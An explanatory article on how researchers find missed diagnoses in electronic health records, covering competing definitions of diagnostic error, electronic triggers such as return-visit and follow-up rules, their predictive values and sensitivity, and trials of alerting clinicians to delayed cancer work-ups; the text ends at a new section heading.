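# Finding missed diagnoses in electronic health records, and what this means for machine-learning detection

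## Diagnostic errors and the traces they leave in health records

A diagnostic error is a missed, delayed or wrong diagnosis. *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a report from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, concluded that most people will experience at least one diagnostic error in their lifetime, but found the research too patchy to estimate how many occur each year. Hospitals and clinics have trouble finding their own errors because a wrong diagnosis looks much like a right one at the time.

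Most health care providers now keep electronic health records, databases that hold each patient's notes, orders, test results and diagnosis codes. Researchers can search thousands of these records for patterns that often follow a diagnostic error, then have clinicians read the suspicious ones. Researchers have also built machine-learning classifiers, and more recently used large language models, to do parts of this work.

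### One patient's record

In an invented example, a 58-year-old woman comes to an emergency department on 3 March with dizziness and vomiting that began that morning. A nurse enters her arrival time, a one-line complaint, her pulse and her blood pressure. The doctor examines her and types a free-text note. He orders blood tests and a heart tracing, and each order and each numerical result is time-stamped. Nobody orders a brain scan, and the record shows this only by the absence of an order. That afternoon the doctor sends her home with a diagnosis of benign vertigo, a harmless disorder of the inner ear. A coder records the diagnosis as H81.1, its code in the International Classification of Diseases, which hospitals use for billing and statistics.

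On 12 March an ambulance brings her back, unable to stand. A scan shows a stroke in the cerebellum, the part of the brain that coordinates movement. The record gains a radiologist's report, an admission order, inpatient notes and the code I63, for a stroke caused by a blocked artery.

The record contains a code for vertigo, a code for stroke nine days later, and the note from 3 March, the date researchers would call the index visit. No entry is labelled "missed diagnosis", and much of what a reviewer would want to know is missing. Doctors seldom write down which alternatives they considered or why they left out a test, as the National Academies committee pointed out. It is also often hard to tell from a chart whether anyone explained the diagnosis to the patient.

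### Five definitions, three versions of the case

The codes do not contain enough information to determine whether the doctor made an error on 3 March. The answer also depends on how "error" is defined. Khan, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Two decades of diagnostic safety research*, set out five widely used definitions and found that none had become universal.

Graber and colleagues (2005) judged a diagnosis by later findings. It was delayed if enough information had been available earlier, wrong if clinicians made another diagnosis before the correct one, and missed if nobody ever made it. They allowed for "no-fault" errors, in which an unusual presentation or misleading information from the patient prevented the correct diagnosis. Schiff and colleagues (2009) defined a diagnostic error as a mistake or failure anywhere in the diagnostic process, from access to care through follow-up,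 that led to a missed, delayed or wrong diagnosis. Hardeep Singh (2014) defined it as a missed opportunity, meaning that someone could have done something different, given the evidence available at the time, and reached the correct diagnosis sooner.

The National Academies committee defined diagnostic error from the patient's perspective, as a failure to establish an accurate and timely explanation of the patient's health problem or to communicate that explanation to the patient. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) later combined these ideas in its incident-reporting forms, which define a "diagnostic safety event" as either a missed opportunity to diagnose, judged on the information available at the time, or an available diagnosis that never reached the patient.

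Suppose the doctor's own note from 3 March records that the patient had double vision and veered to the left when she walked. Both signs suggest a problem in the brain rather than the inner ear, but he did nothing about either. This is an error under all five definitions.

Suppose instead that he examined her thoroughly and found only signs consistent with an inner-ear disorder. A clot already forming in an artery at the back of her neck was causing the dizziness, but no sign that day would have revealed it. This is a no-fault error under Graber's definition, because the vertigo diagnosis was still wrong. It is not an error under Schiff's, Singh's or AHRQ's, because nobody failed at anything. The National Academies' definition is harder to apply. On a plain reading, the inaccurate explanation she received is enough to make this an error. Yet the committee also tied timeliness to a realistic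 expectation of how long a diagnosis takes, and accepted that conscientious clinicians will sometimes be unable to reach one.

Or suppose that the department did scan her. A neurologist reads the images that evening, after she has gone home, diagnoses a small stroke and writes her a letter, which goes to an old address. A second and larger stroke follows nine days later. A clinician reached the right diagnosis within hours, so neither Graber's wording nor Singh's applies. Schiff's list of process failures includes poor follow-up, but the failure has to produce a missed, wrong or delayed diagnosis, and here the diagnosis was on file. For the National Academies and AHRQ the undelivered letter is enough. (If the scan report had sat unread, so that no clinician treating her ever made the diagnosis, the case would be a missed opportunity in Singh's sense as well.)

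| Definition | Signs present and ignored | Disease not yet detectable | Patient never told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graber, 2005 | Error | No-fault error | No error |
| Schiff, 2009 | Error | No error | Doubtful |
| Singh, 2014 | Error | No error | No error |
| National Academies, 2015 | Error | Arguable | Error |
| AHRQ | Event | No event | Event |

Real cases are harder to judge than these, mostly because it is hard to tell signs that were ignored from signs that had not yet appeared. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* (Zwaan and Singh, 2015) describes a patient with a cough and a temperature of 37.9°C whose doctor diagnoses influenza. Two days later the temperature is 38.9°C and an X-ray shows pneumonia. Either the disease progressed in those two days or the first doctor failed to hear crackles in the chest. If the first note doesn't mention the chest, a later reader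 has little evidence to tell which happened.

They also report a debate among experts about a woman with abdominal pain. Her doctor considered a bowel obstruction, discussed it with her, and tried a constipation medicine first to spare her a CT scan. She came back the next day with an obstruction caused by a hernia. Most of the experts would call this a delayed diagnosis if the hernia had looked likely at the first visit, but waiting could count as good practice if it had looked very unlikely. The reviewer therefore has to estimate how likely the hernia looked at that visit, already knowing that she had one. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which is called hindsight bias.

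None of the five definitions requires harm. Newman-Toker and colleagues proposed counting "misdiagnosis-related harms" instead, and *Framing diagnostic error* (2024) lists this definition beside the others. A count of errors and a count of harms can each include cases that the other leaves out. Lyratzopoulos, Vedsted and Singh (2015), in *Understanding missed opportunities for more timely diagnosis of cancer in symptomatic patients*, stress that some delays involve no missed opportunity and that some missed opportunities do no damage.

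Singh's definition is more practical for searching records because it ties the error to a dated visit and to information that should be in the file. *Missed diagnostic opportunities and English general practice*, the 2015 protocol for a review of family doctors' records, presents it as a remedy for older definitions, which could count a diagnosis as an error even if nothing had gone wrong in the process. The drawback is that Singh's definition excludes undelivered letters as well as these no-fault errors.

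### Why reports, lawsuits and autopsies contain so few errors

Most hospitals ask staff to report safety incidents. The emergency doctor in the example would have to know there was something to report, but he may never hear about the stroke. The ward staff who admit her on 12 March see a patient with a stroke and have no particular reason to look up who saw her on 3 March.

Incident reports seem to undercount diagnostic errors. *Diagnostic error in the emergency department* (Hussain, Cooper and colleagues, 2019) used a database of more than 13 million incident reports from England and Wales, of which diagnostic errors made up 0.5 percent. On review, only 2,288 (42 percent) of the 5,412 reports that emergency staff had filed under diagnostic error between 2013 and 2015 met the study's criteria; many of the rest had too little detail or concerned something else. In a 2012 hospital comparison,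 *A Comprehensive Overview of Medical Error in Hospitals*, problems of diagnosis or assessment made up 0.8 percent of incident reports but 16 percent of the events that reviewers found in the charts of patients who had died, a twentyfold gap. Patients who died are a special group, so the gap overstates the shortfall in reporting by an unknown amount.

Under-reporting extends beyond diagnosis. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a 2025 report from the inspector general of the US health department, found that hospitals' own reporting and surveillance systems had missed half of all harms among hospitalised Medicare patients, in many cases because staff did not think of the event as harm. In 2012 HHS OIG had put the figure at 86 percent. Doctors are slow to volunteer diagnostic errors in particular because, as Khan and colleagues describe, people still tend to blame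 such errors on the individual doctor's skill or intellect.

Malpractice claims are detailed, but they cover a small and unrepresentative sample of cases. According to figures collected by the National Academies committee, 3.6 percent of negligent injuries lead to a claim, compared with 3.2 percent of injuries without negligence, so a claim is weak evidence that anyone was at fault. Claims also lean towards severe harm. Those about diagnosis take an average of five years from incident to settlement, which is slow for a hospital that wants to learn from them.

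Autopsies come closest to a definite answer, but they are rare. In 1994, the last year with national US figures, pathologists performed them in fewer than 6 percent of non-forensic deaths. Doctors and families request autopsies more often when the diagnosis was in doubt, which inflates the error rate among the bodies examined. Autopsies also can't reveal errors in patients who survived, such as the woman with the stroke.

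### Search first, then read

Reviewing charts at random doesn't depend on someone having noticed an error, but most charts contain none. In a Dutch study cited by the National Academies committee, harm from a diagnostic error occurred in 0.4 percent of hospital admissions. At that rate, a reviewer would have to read about 250 random charts to find one case. For emergency departments, which may see 100,000 patients a year, *Identification of diagnostic discrepancies as a quality assurance measure in emergency medicine* (2026) concludes that following up every diagnosis may not be feasible.

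The usual solution has two stages. An analyst first writes a rule, called an electronic trigger, and runs it over the whole database. Hospitals already used triggers to look for drug harms. For example, a dose of naloxone, which reverses opioids, suggests that a patient received too much of one. For the dizziness case, the rule could select every patient sent home from the emergency department with a code for dizziness or vertigo and then admitted to hospital within 30 days with a code for stroke. The analyst adds exclusions, such as planned admissions, and checks a few charts to confirm that the codes mean what the rule assumes. Then a clinician reads each flagged chart and decides whether there was an error, often using a structured form such as the Revised Safer Dx Instrument.

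Khan and colleagues call this combination of event detection and standardised chart review a prevailing approach. In *Operational Measurement of Diagnostic Safety*, Singh, Bradford and Goeschel (2020) compared a dozen ways of finding errors by their likely yield for the effort. They rated random chart review "very small", incident reports "small", malpractice claims "medium" and chart review after an electronic trigger "very large". These ratings are expert estimates, not measurements. Even a good trigger leaves reviewers with many records to read. In *Epidemiology of diagnostic errors in pediatric emergency departments using electronic triggers* (2025), 2,937 flagged visits were narrowed to 151 detailed reviews and 76 missed opportunities.

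The method misses some cases however carefully reviewers read the charts, because the rule for dizziness needs a second event in the same database. If the woman has her stroke in another city, dies at home, or recovers from a small stroke without going back, the database has no I63 code and nobody opens her chart. Recovery is probably the most common of these, since many people get better whatever diagnosis they receive.

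### Measuring how well a search works

Suppose a health system runs a trigger over 1,000 visits, and a reviewer then reads every chart, flagged or not. The counts below are invented.

| | Real error | No error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of visits that contain an error, here 50 in 1,000, or 5 percent. Sensitivity is the share of errors that the trigger flags, 40 of 50, or 80 percent. Specificity is the share of error-free visits that it does not flag, 890 of 950, or about 94 percent. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged visits that contain an error, 40 of 100, and a department can use it to estimate how much of its reviewers' time will go to false alarms. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged visits that are free of error, 890 of 900, or about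 99 percent. This value is less impressive than it sounds, because a trigger that flagged no visits would still score 95 percent.

A trigger's predictive values change with prevalence, even when its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If the 50 errors in the table were spread over 10,000 visits instead of 1,000, the trigger would still catch 40 of them, but it would also flag about 630 visits without an error, and its positive predictive value would fall from 40 percent to about 6 percent. A predictive value measured in a high-risk group therefore does not apply to a general clinic.

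In practice, nobody reads all 900 unflagged charts. Reviewers read the flagged charts, which gives the positive predictive value, and perhaps a random sample of 100 unflagged ones. The true sensitivity here is 80 percent, with 10 errors among the 900 unflagged charts. A sample of 100 will contain none of those errors about three times in ten, and the reviewers would then estimate a sensitivity of 100 percent. If the sample contained two, they would estimate 18 missed errors and a sensitivity of 69 percent. Published sensitivities for rare errors are therefore somewhat suspect.

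The column headed "Real error" also hides a judgement. The reference standard, meaning whatever evaluators treat as the truth, is usually a clinician's reading of the chart, and clinicians disagree. Kappa measures how far two reviewers agree beyond what chance would produce. If p<sub>o</sub> is the proportion of cases on which they agree and p<sub>e</sub> the proportion on which they would agree by luck, then

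κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Suppose two reviewers read the 100 flagged charts and each finds an error in 40. Both find an error in 30 of the charts and no error in 50, so p<sub>o</sub> is 0.80. Two people who each said "error" at random 40 percent of the time would agree on 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52 of the charts, so chance could account for much of the reviewers' agreement. Kappa is then 0.28 / 0.48, or about 0.58, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

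### Looking back and warning ahead

Finding past errors and preventing new ones are separate tasks, though both may use a program that searches the same records and lists patients. Retrospective detection looks for visits where a diagnostic error has already occurred, so that a department can learn from them. A diagnostic aid has to warn the doctor before the patient leaves.

The difference is mainly in what information is available. The dizziness rule relies on the admission on 12 March, which has not yet happened on 3 March. On that day, the record shows only a middle-aged woman with vertigo, like many other patients who have nothing wrong with their brains. A trigger can therefore be excellent at finding missed strokes in last year's records but useless at the bedside.

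Mistakes also have different consequences. A false flag in a retrospective search wastes some of a reviewer's time, while a false warning interrupts a doctor during a shift and may send a patient for a scan she does not need. Singh and colleagues worry that measurement can also lead to unnecessary tests, because a hospital that tracks only missed strokes may end up ordering magnetic resonance imaging for everybody with dizziness. Zwaan and Singh make a similar point about coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten that doctors often miss. More testing of people with chronic diarrhoea would find more cases, but some patients with irritable bowel syndrome would get a false-positive result and be wrongly diagnosed with coeliac disease.

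Some triggers fall between the two tasks. A rule can flag abnormal test results that nobody has acted on, such as a chest X-ray with a suspicious shadow and no further scan or biopsy within 30 days. The lapse has already begun, but there may still be time to call the patient before it does harm. The interval is hard to choose. A search two weeks after a stool test found blood will mostly turn up patients who are just starting their work-up, and reminders will annoy them and their doctors. If the search is run after six months or a year, any cancer causing the bleeding has had that long to grow.

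## Searching primary care records for missed diagnoses

Patients usually take a new symptom to a primary care doctor first. The visit is short, the next one may be months away, and a missed diagnosis is often discovered elsewhere, such as in an emergency department or a cancer clinic. Researchers have therefore built triggers based on what happens after the visit. Some flag patients who needed care again unexpectedly soon, and others flag abnormal test results with no follow-up tests.

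### Patients who came back within two weeks

Singh, Giardina and colleagues (2012), in *Electronic health record-based surveillance of diagnostic errors in primary care*, searched 212,165 primary care visits from a one-year period. About half took place at a large Veterans Affairs (VA) facility, part of the US government's health system for military veterans, and half in a private health system. Trigger 1 selected visits followed by an unplanned hospital admission between 24 hours and 14 days later. Trigger 2 selected any other visits followed within 14 days by an unscheduled trip to primary care, an urgent care clinic or an emergency room. The remaining visits served as controls.

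The team set the 14-day limit after pilot reviews. When they allowed three or four weeks, the second visit was less related to the first, and a smaller share of returns were due to errors. A window this short excludes any disease that takes two months to get worse. Researchers using English records from 2014 to 2017 chose a three-day window and counted only patients who took themselves to hospital after seeing a GP (a general practitioner, or family doctor).

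Singh and colleagues designed the query to exclude planned admissions. They also left out remote satellite clinics, because patients there were more likely to go to another hospital after hours, and the search could not detect those visits. Reviewers still had to set aside some charts, including those for visits with no notes, patients who left before anyone saw them, patients who saw only a nurse, dietician or social worker, and patients who had refused a hospital admission that the doctor advised. The team counted all of these as false positives. These charts made up 15.6 percent of the Trigger 1 charts, down from 34.1 percent when the group tried an earlier version in a clinic for trainee doctors.

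Physicians from outside institutions read a sample of charts from each group without knowing which trigger, if any, had selected each one. They looked for missed opportunities in Singh's sense, considering both the information already available at the index visit and what the doctor could easily have obtained then. For instance, breathlessness, swollen ankles and crackles in the chest should make a doctor think of heart failure. A later admission did not count as a missed opportunity if the doctor had recorded the right diagnosis and tried treatment at home first.

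The reviewers found errors in 141 of 674 Trigger 1 charts (20.9 percent), 36 of 669 Trigger 2 charts (5.4 percent) and 13 of 614 control charts (2.1 percent). To find one error, a clinician would have to read about five charts from Trigger 1, 19 from Trigger 2 or 47 from the controls. Singh and colleagues estimated that the Trigger 1 error rate could rise to 24.8 percent if better coding let the computer discard unusable charts automatically.

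The triggers' predictive values were similar at both sites, but the number of flagged visits differed. Trigger 1 flagged 220 charts in the private system and roughly 870 at the VA facility, from almost the same number of visits. Veterans may be sicker and hospitalized more often. Whatever the reason, a raw count of flagged visits is a poor way to compare the quality of diagnosis in two health systems.

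### How many errors the triggers miss

The reviewers also read control charts, so we can estimate how many errors the triggers missed. Singh, Meyer and Thomas (2014), in *The frequency of diagnostic errors in outpatient care*, multiplied the number of visits in each group by the error rate in the reviewed charts. For the controls, this gives 193,810 × 13/614, or about 4,104 errors.

| Group | Visits | Charts read | Errors found | Estimated errors | Share of all estimated errors |
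|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger 1 | 1,086 | 674 | 141 | 227 | 4% |
| Trigger 2 | 14,777 | 669 | 36 | 795 | 16% |
| Controls | 193,810 | 614 | 13 | 4,104 | 80% |
| Total | 209,673 | 1,957 | 190 | 5,126 | 100% |

(The three groups add up to about 2,500 fewer visits than the 212,165 in the original search. The paper gives no reason, but the gap is too small to matter here.)

Trigger 1 therefore has a sensitivity of about 4 percent, and the two triggers together catch about 20 percent of the estimated errors. For the other 80 percent, nothing unusual happened in the two weeks after the visit, at least within the same health system. Those patients may have recovered, gone to another hospital, or become ill later. Trigger 1 is still an efficient way to find errors to learn from, but it finds errors that quickly put people in hospital, and these are probably not representative of the rest.

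Singh, Meyer and Thomas used the same numbers for a much better-known estimate. They divided the 5,126 errors by the 81,483 patients in the search, which gave 6.29 percent. About 80.5 percent of US adults seek outpatient care in a given year, so the rate for all adults came to 5.06 percent. They added 0.02 percentage points from two other studies to account for missed colorectal and lung cancers, which brought the total to 5.08 percent, or about 12 million US adults a year. They judged that about half of these errors could lead to severe harm.

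The 13 control charts in which reviewers found errors account for about 9.6 million of the 12 million. Each of these charts represents about 316 visits in the two health systems and, once scaled to the country, roughly 740,000 adults. If the reviewers had found 10 errors among the controls instead of 13, the national figure would have dropped by more than two million. A change of that size is easy to imagine because reviewers often disagreed (kappa was 0.37 in the triggered charts).

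Sampling error alone makes the estimate rather loose. The standard 95 percent interval for 13 errors in 614 charts is

0.0212 ± 1.96 × √(0.0212 × 0.9788 / 614)

or about 1.0 to 3.3 percent. The abstract of the 2012 study prints the lower limit as 0.1 percent, which looks like a misprint for 1.0. With the correct interval, the control visits contained somewhere between 1,900 and 6,300 errors. If everything else in the calculation stays fixed, the national figure then runs from about 7 million to about 17 million adults, and the share of errors that the two triggers catch runs from about 35 percent down to 14 percent.

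The central estimate may also be too high or too low. Dividing errors by patients assumes that no patient had more than one error, which pushes the figure up. Patients in the search averaged 2.6 visits each, and those with complicated illnesses presumably had more visits and so more chances of a second error. Singh, Meyer and Thomas think the true rate could be well over 5 percent, because charts leave things out and their triggers could not capture every type of error. Incomplete charts are a good reason to expect an undercount, but the triggers' limits are a less convincing one, because the control charts were included to account for errors the triggers missed. The estimate also assumes that two health systems represent the whole country.

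A newer trigger based on return visits has the same problem with sensitivity. Researchers at a large VA facility applied it to 128,761 primary care visits held by telephone or video in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. The trigger flagged visits that were followed within 10 days by an unplanned visit to primary care, an emergency department or a hospital. Only 434 visits were flagged, and 318 remained after the researchers excluded injuries and childbirth. Reviewers read 100 of these records and found 11 missed opportunities, a positive predictive value of 11 percent.

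At that rate, the 318 flagged visits contained about 35 missed opportunities. Nobody reviewed the records of the unflagged visits, so the total is unknown. Even if telehealth visits had errors only a tenth as often as the control visits in 2012, there would have been about 270 errors, and the trigger would have found about one in eight.

### Reading English consultations at random

Cheraghi-Sohi, Holland and colleagues (2021), in *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, selected consultations at random instead of using a trigger. In each of 21 English general practices, two trained GPs independently read the notes of 100 adult consultations from 2013 and 2014. When either GP suspected a missed opportunity, the two reviewed the case together. According to the paper's supplement, they also considered the patient's encounters with other services over the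 following nine months, and whether the final diagnosis had evolved from the first one or had presented unusually.

Across 2,057 consultations, the GPs agreed that a missed opportunity was possible, likely or certain in 89, or 4.3 percent. This is about twice the rate in the American control charts. English GPs may not have been any worse at diagnosis, since the English count includes "possible" cases, while the American reviewers had to answer yes or no. The English figure is more precise because it rests on 89 cases instead of 13. Its 95 percent interval is about 3.4 to 5.2 percent if the consultations are treated as independent, but consultations within one practice resemble each other, so the real interval is probably wider.

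A rate below 5 percent still means many missed diagnostic opportunities in a country where people see GPs so often. *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* (2021), Patient Safety Learning's summary of the study, puts the number of patients potentially at risk of avoidable harm at several million a year.

Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, reported that the 89 missed opportunities included urine infections, nine metabolic or hormonal problems and five tumours. Most of the triggers that researchers have built for primary care concern cancer, which is understandable because a late cancer diagnosis can do so much harm. But cancer accounted for only about 6 percent of the missed opportunities in this sample. The GPs read 23 consultations, each of them twice, for every missed opportunity they found.

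### Test results that nobody followed up

A colon cancer can grow for months before the patient needs hospital care, so a 14-day trigger will rarely catch it. But the record may already contain a warning, such as blood in a stool sample. A follow-up trigger selects patients with one of these "red flags" and checks whether they received follow-up in time.

Murphy, Laxmisan and colleagues built four triggers at two US health systems (*Electronic health record-based triggers to detect potential delays in cancer diagnosis*, 2013). One searched for men with a raised level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood that can indicate prostate cancer. Researchers have since described how to build a trigger in seven steps, and the PSA trigger illustrates each one.

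1. *Choose the error.* It should be harmful, reasonably common and preventable. Doctors often fail to follow up raised PSA results.
2. *Define it exactly.* The team settled on a PSA between 4.0 and 15.0 nanograms per millilitre, with no repeat test, biopsy or referral to a urologist within 90 days. They left out higher values because the health systems already had stronger alerts for them, and because most of those men had known cancer.
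3. *Find the data.* Laboratory values, orders and diagnosis codes are easy to search. A remark in a doctor's free-text note is much harder to use.
4. *Write the query.* It first collects every patient of the right age and sex with the red flag. It then removes those who don't need follow-up, such as men with known prostate cancer or a terminal illness, and finally those who have already had it.
5. *Test it against charts.* For each criterion, clinicians read ten records that met it and ten that did not. They found that doctors often recorded prostatitis, a harmless cause of a raised PSA, under the code for a urinary infection, so the team could not rely on that code.
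6. *Measure its performance.* The team calculated the positive predictive value.
7. *Refine it and repeat.*

The finished query began with 292,587 patients, of whom 1,082 had the red flag. It removed 168 who did not need follow-up and 488 who had received it, which left 426. Reviewers read all 426 charts and confirmed that 299 patients, or 70.2 percent, had not had timely follow-up. The other three triggers selected patients who had a sign of colorectal cancer but no colonoscopy within 60 days. Their positive predictive values were 66.7 percent for blood detected in a stool test, 67.5 percent for iron-deficiency anaemia and 58.3 percent for visible bleeding.

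These values are about three times as high as that of Trigger 1, but the reviewers were answering an easier question. They had to decide whether a test had happened by a certain date, which a chart usually shows. A late test did not necessarily mean that the doctor had made a mistake. When follow-up of a positive stool test was late, the doctor had usually ordered a colonoscopy, but it had not taken place within 60 days. Some patients missed their appointments or could not get one soon enough. In 63.5 percent of the late PSA cases, the notes gave no reason for the delay, so the doctor may have overlooked the result or decided to wait without writing it down.

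Most of the patients with late follow-up were not found to have cancer either. Within two years, doctors had found prostate cancer or a high-grade precursor in 33 of the 299 men. They had found colorectal cancer in 6 of the 168 patients flagged by the other three triggers and confirmed by reviewers as having late follow-up. From those six, Murphy and colleagues estimated 26 cases across all the flagged charts, and Singh, Meyer and Thomas used that figure for colorectal cancer in their national estimate.

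Most false alarms occurred because relevant information, such as a colonoscopy at an outside hospital, was recorded only in the notes. The team also could not run the bleeding trigger at one health system because that system used the same code for bright red blood and for melena, the black stool that comes from bleeding higher in the gut.

Murphy and colleagues did not measure sensitivity, because that would have required reading a vast number of unflagged charts. By design, a follow-up trigger can only detect red flags recorded in searchable form. If a patient complains of tiredness and the doctor never orders a blood count, there is no abnormal result to find, and the trigger will not flag the patient.

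The code transfers fairly well between hospitals. *Translating electronic health record-based patient safety algorithms from research to clinical practice* (2022) describes how researchers moved triggers for lung and colorectal cancer to 11 VA sites and to Geisinger, a large health system in Pennsylvania. They sent the code to each VA site instead of running it centrally, partly because local staff know their own safety problems best. *Medical Home Implementation and Follow-Up of Cancer-Related Abnormal Test Results* (2024) used triggers for six kinds of test on 14 years of national VA data.

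### Telling doctors about the delay

A follow-up trigger often finds a lapse while it is still going on, so someone can call the doctor. Murphy, Wu and colleagues tested this in a cluster-randomised trial published in 2015. They randomly assigned 72 doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners to receive warnings or to carry on as usual. The triggers searched the records of about 118,400 patients. Follow-up counted as late after 30 days for lung cancer, 60 for colon cancer and 90 for prostate cancer, according to ecancer's *Electronic trigger reduces delays in evaluation for cancer diagnosis*.

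The triggers flagged 1,256 patients. Researchers read their charts and confirmed a delay in 749, so clinicians never saw the 507 false alarms. After 16 patients dropped out because their clinicians had left, 369 remained in the intervention group and 364 in the control group. The team first sent each intervention patient's clinician a secure e-mail. If nothing happened within a week, they telephoned the clinician or a nurse up to three times, and as a last resort they told the clinic director.

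Meyer, Murphy and Singh (2016), in *Communicating Findings of Delayed Diagnostic Evaluation to Primary Care Providers*, report that among patients with a red flag for colorectal cancer, the median time to evaluation was 104 days in the intervention group and 200 in the control group. For prostate cancer, 40 percent of patients had been evaluated after 144 days in the intervention group and after 192 days in the control group. The lung cancer trigger found only 19 patients with delays, too few for a clear result (65 days against 93, p = 0.59). By the final review, seven months after the red flag, 73.4 percent of the intervention group had been evaluated, compared with 52.2 percent of the control group.

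The trial is good evidence that the warnings sped up testing, but it was too small and too short to show whether they improved anyone's health. Doctors diagnosed cancer in 13 patients in the intervention group and 10 in the control group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The e-mails led to follow-up in only 41 of 369 cases (11.1 percent). Telephone calls led to follow-up in 225 of the remaining 328 (68.6 percent), and calls to nurses worked about as well as calls to doctors. So the benefit depended on a researcher who had read the chart and was willing to keep calling. A health system that bought only the software and used it to message doctors should probably expect a smaller effect.

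An Australian trial of a system closer to that arrangement found no clear benefit. Chima, Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Future Health Today and patients at risk of undiagnosed cancer*, randomly assigned 44 general practices to receive software with either cancer recommendations or a kidney disease module. Four later withdrew. Each night the cancer software searched the practice's records for anaemia, iron deficiency, a high platelet count or a raised PSA. It showed advice when a GP opened a flagged patient's record and listed all flagged patients in an audit tool. The practices also received training and support but could use the software as they liked.

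After a year, 76.0 percent of the 3,709 flagged patients in the intervention practices had received the recommended follow-up, compared with 70.0 percent of 3,846 in the control practices. After adjusting for differences between practices, the estimated gain was 2.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −2.8 to 7.9. The 70 percent rate in the control practices left much less room for improvement than Chima and colleagues had expected, because they had planned the trial assuming a rate of only 30 percent.

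The two trials differed in other ways besides the telephone calls. The American researchers contacted clinicians only about patients whose follow-up was already late, so all of these patients had something to gain. The Australian software flagged everyone with a recent abnormal result, including the large majority whose GPs would have acted anyway. It also counted a fairly wide range of responses as follow-up, such as a repeat blood test or a prescription for iron in patients with anaemia. It is hard to tell which of these differences mattered most.

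### Working backwards from a cancer diagnosis

A third approach is to start with patients who have cancer and check whether they were diagnosed in worrying circumstances. This avoids the problem of rare events, because every patient has the disease. Kapadia, Zimolzak and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Implementation of a Digital Quality Measure of Emergency Cancer Diagnosis*, counted "emergency presentations", defined as new cancer diagnoses within 30 days after an emergency department visit or hospital stay. At the VA, emergency presentations made up 20.9 percent of lung cancers and 22.4 percent of colorectal cancers. At Geisinger, the figures were 9.4 and 7.5 percent.

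The team then read 100 charts for each cancer in each health system. Between 72 and 90 percent of the flagged cases were true emergency presentations, depending on the site and the cancer. Missed opportunities preceded between 48.8 and 84.9 percent. Patients with emergency presentations also had higher odds of dying within a year, by a factor of 1.83 for colorectal cancer and about 1.74 for lung cancer, even after adjustment for stage and demographics. (The abstract gives 1.78 for lung cancer, but 1.74 is the figure in an accompanying editorial, and it fits the published interval better.)

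The much lower rates at Geisinger may reflect better care or missing data. *Emergency cancer diagnosis in older adults* (2026) used bills sent to Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, and found a rate of emergency presentation nearly twice that in recent estimates from health records. Medicare patients are older, which could explain some of the gap. But Medicare also receives bills from every hospital a patient visits, while a health system's own records often omit care given elsewhere.

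Researchers also disagree about how strongly an emergency presentation suggests a mistake. Some cancers grow fast or cause only vague symptoms, so a patient can end up in an emergency department even if every doctor acted sensibly. In *Predicting the future by studying the past*, the editorial on the Kapadia study, Ray, Elston Lafata and colleagues (2024) argue that aggressive disease can't be the whole explanation. They cite the many missed opportunities in the charts and the higher rates among Black and Hispanic patients. A researcher quoted in The ASCO Post's *Emergency department cancer diagnosis associated with higher mortality across 16 cancer types* (2026) adds that patients whom emergency departments sent home to finish their tests had used primary care about as much as other cancer patients. These patients had therefore been seeing doctors who might have found the cancer earlier.

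Khalaf, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to automate the step that had required chart review in *Digital quality measure of potentially avoidable emergency presentations*. Their rule calls an emergency presentation of colorectal cancer potentially avoidable if the record shows iron-deficiency anaemia or visible bleeding at least 60 days earlier, or a positive stool test at least 180 days earlier. It combines an emergency-presentation measure with a follow-up trigger. The rule had a positive predictive value of 92 percent. Of 9,096 colorectal cancers diagnosed in the VA between 2017 and 2021, 28.1 percent were emergency presentations, and the rule classed 31.6 percent of those as potentially avoidable.

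That 31.6 percent is well below the share of emergency presentations in which Kapadia's reviewers saw missed opportunities. The two samples differ, but the most likely reason is that the rule covers only three warning signs, while a reviewer can also consider weight loss, a change in bowel habits or a worried remark in the notes. The automated measure takes little enough work to run every month across a country, but it probably misses many avoidable cases.

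Another possible signal is the cancer's stage at diagnosis. Zimolzak, Kapadia and colleagues (2025), whose results U.S. Medicine reported, studied patients with colorectal cancer or the most common type of lung cancer who had visited primary care in the two years before diagnosis. They counted advanced (stage III and IV) cancers and reviewed 100 cases of each cancer type at each health system.

| | Lung, VA | Lung, Geisinger | Colorectal, VA | Colorectal, Geisinger |
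|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced stage at diagnosis | 45.9% | 58.3% | 33.2% | 36.2% |
| Advanced cases with a missed opportunity | 58.9% | 77.8% | 66.3% | 69.7% |
| Advanced cases without recommended screening | 16.7% | 16.2% | 11.6% | 6.1% |

The signals that clinicians most often missed were abnormal scans and coughs for lung cancer, and anaemia and blood in the stool for colorectal cancer. Median delays from the first signal to the end of the work-up ranged from 1 to 20 months. For colorectal cancer, the most common contributing factors were patient-related, such as reluctance to have an invasive test, trouble paying for it or missed appointments. A "missed opportunity" in this study therefore does not always mean that a clinician did something wrong. The study also set strict time limits of seven days to begin an assessment and 30 or 60 days to complete it.

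The reviewers read only advanced cases, so their findings don't establish that these delays allowed the cancers to advance. Many patients who learn of their cancer at stage I may also have waited more than 60 days for a colonoscopy. Without a comparison group of early cancers, nobody can tell how much more common delays were among the late ones. The 2012 study of return visits did have a comparison group, made up of 614 control charts.

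## Searching emergency and hospital records for missed diagnoses

Most searches of emergency and hospital records have no such control group, so they cannot show how many errors the rule failed to flag. Triggers otherwise suit emergency departments well, because patients return within days with many of the diseases that emergency doctors most fear missing, such as stroke and appendicitis.

### Six triggers in Veterans Affairs emergency departments

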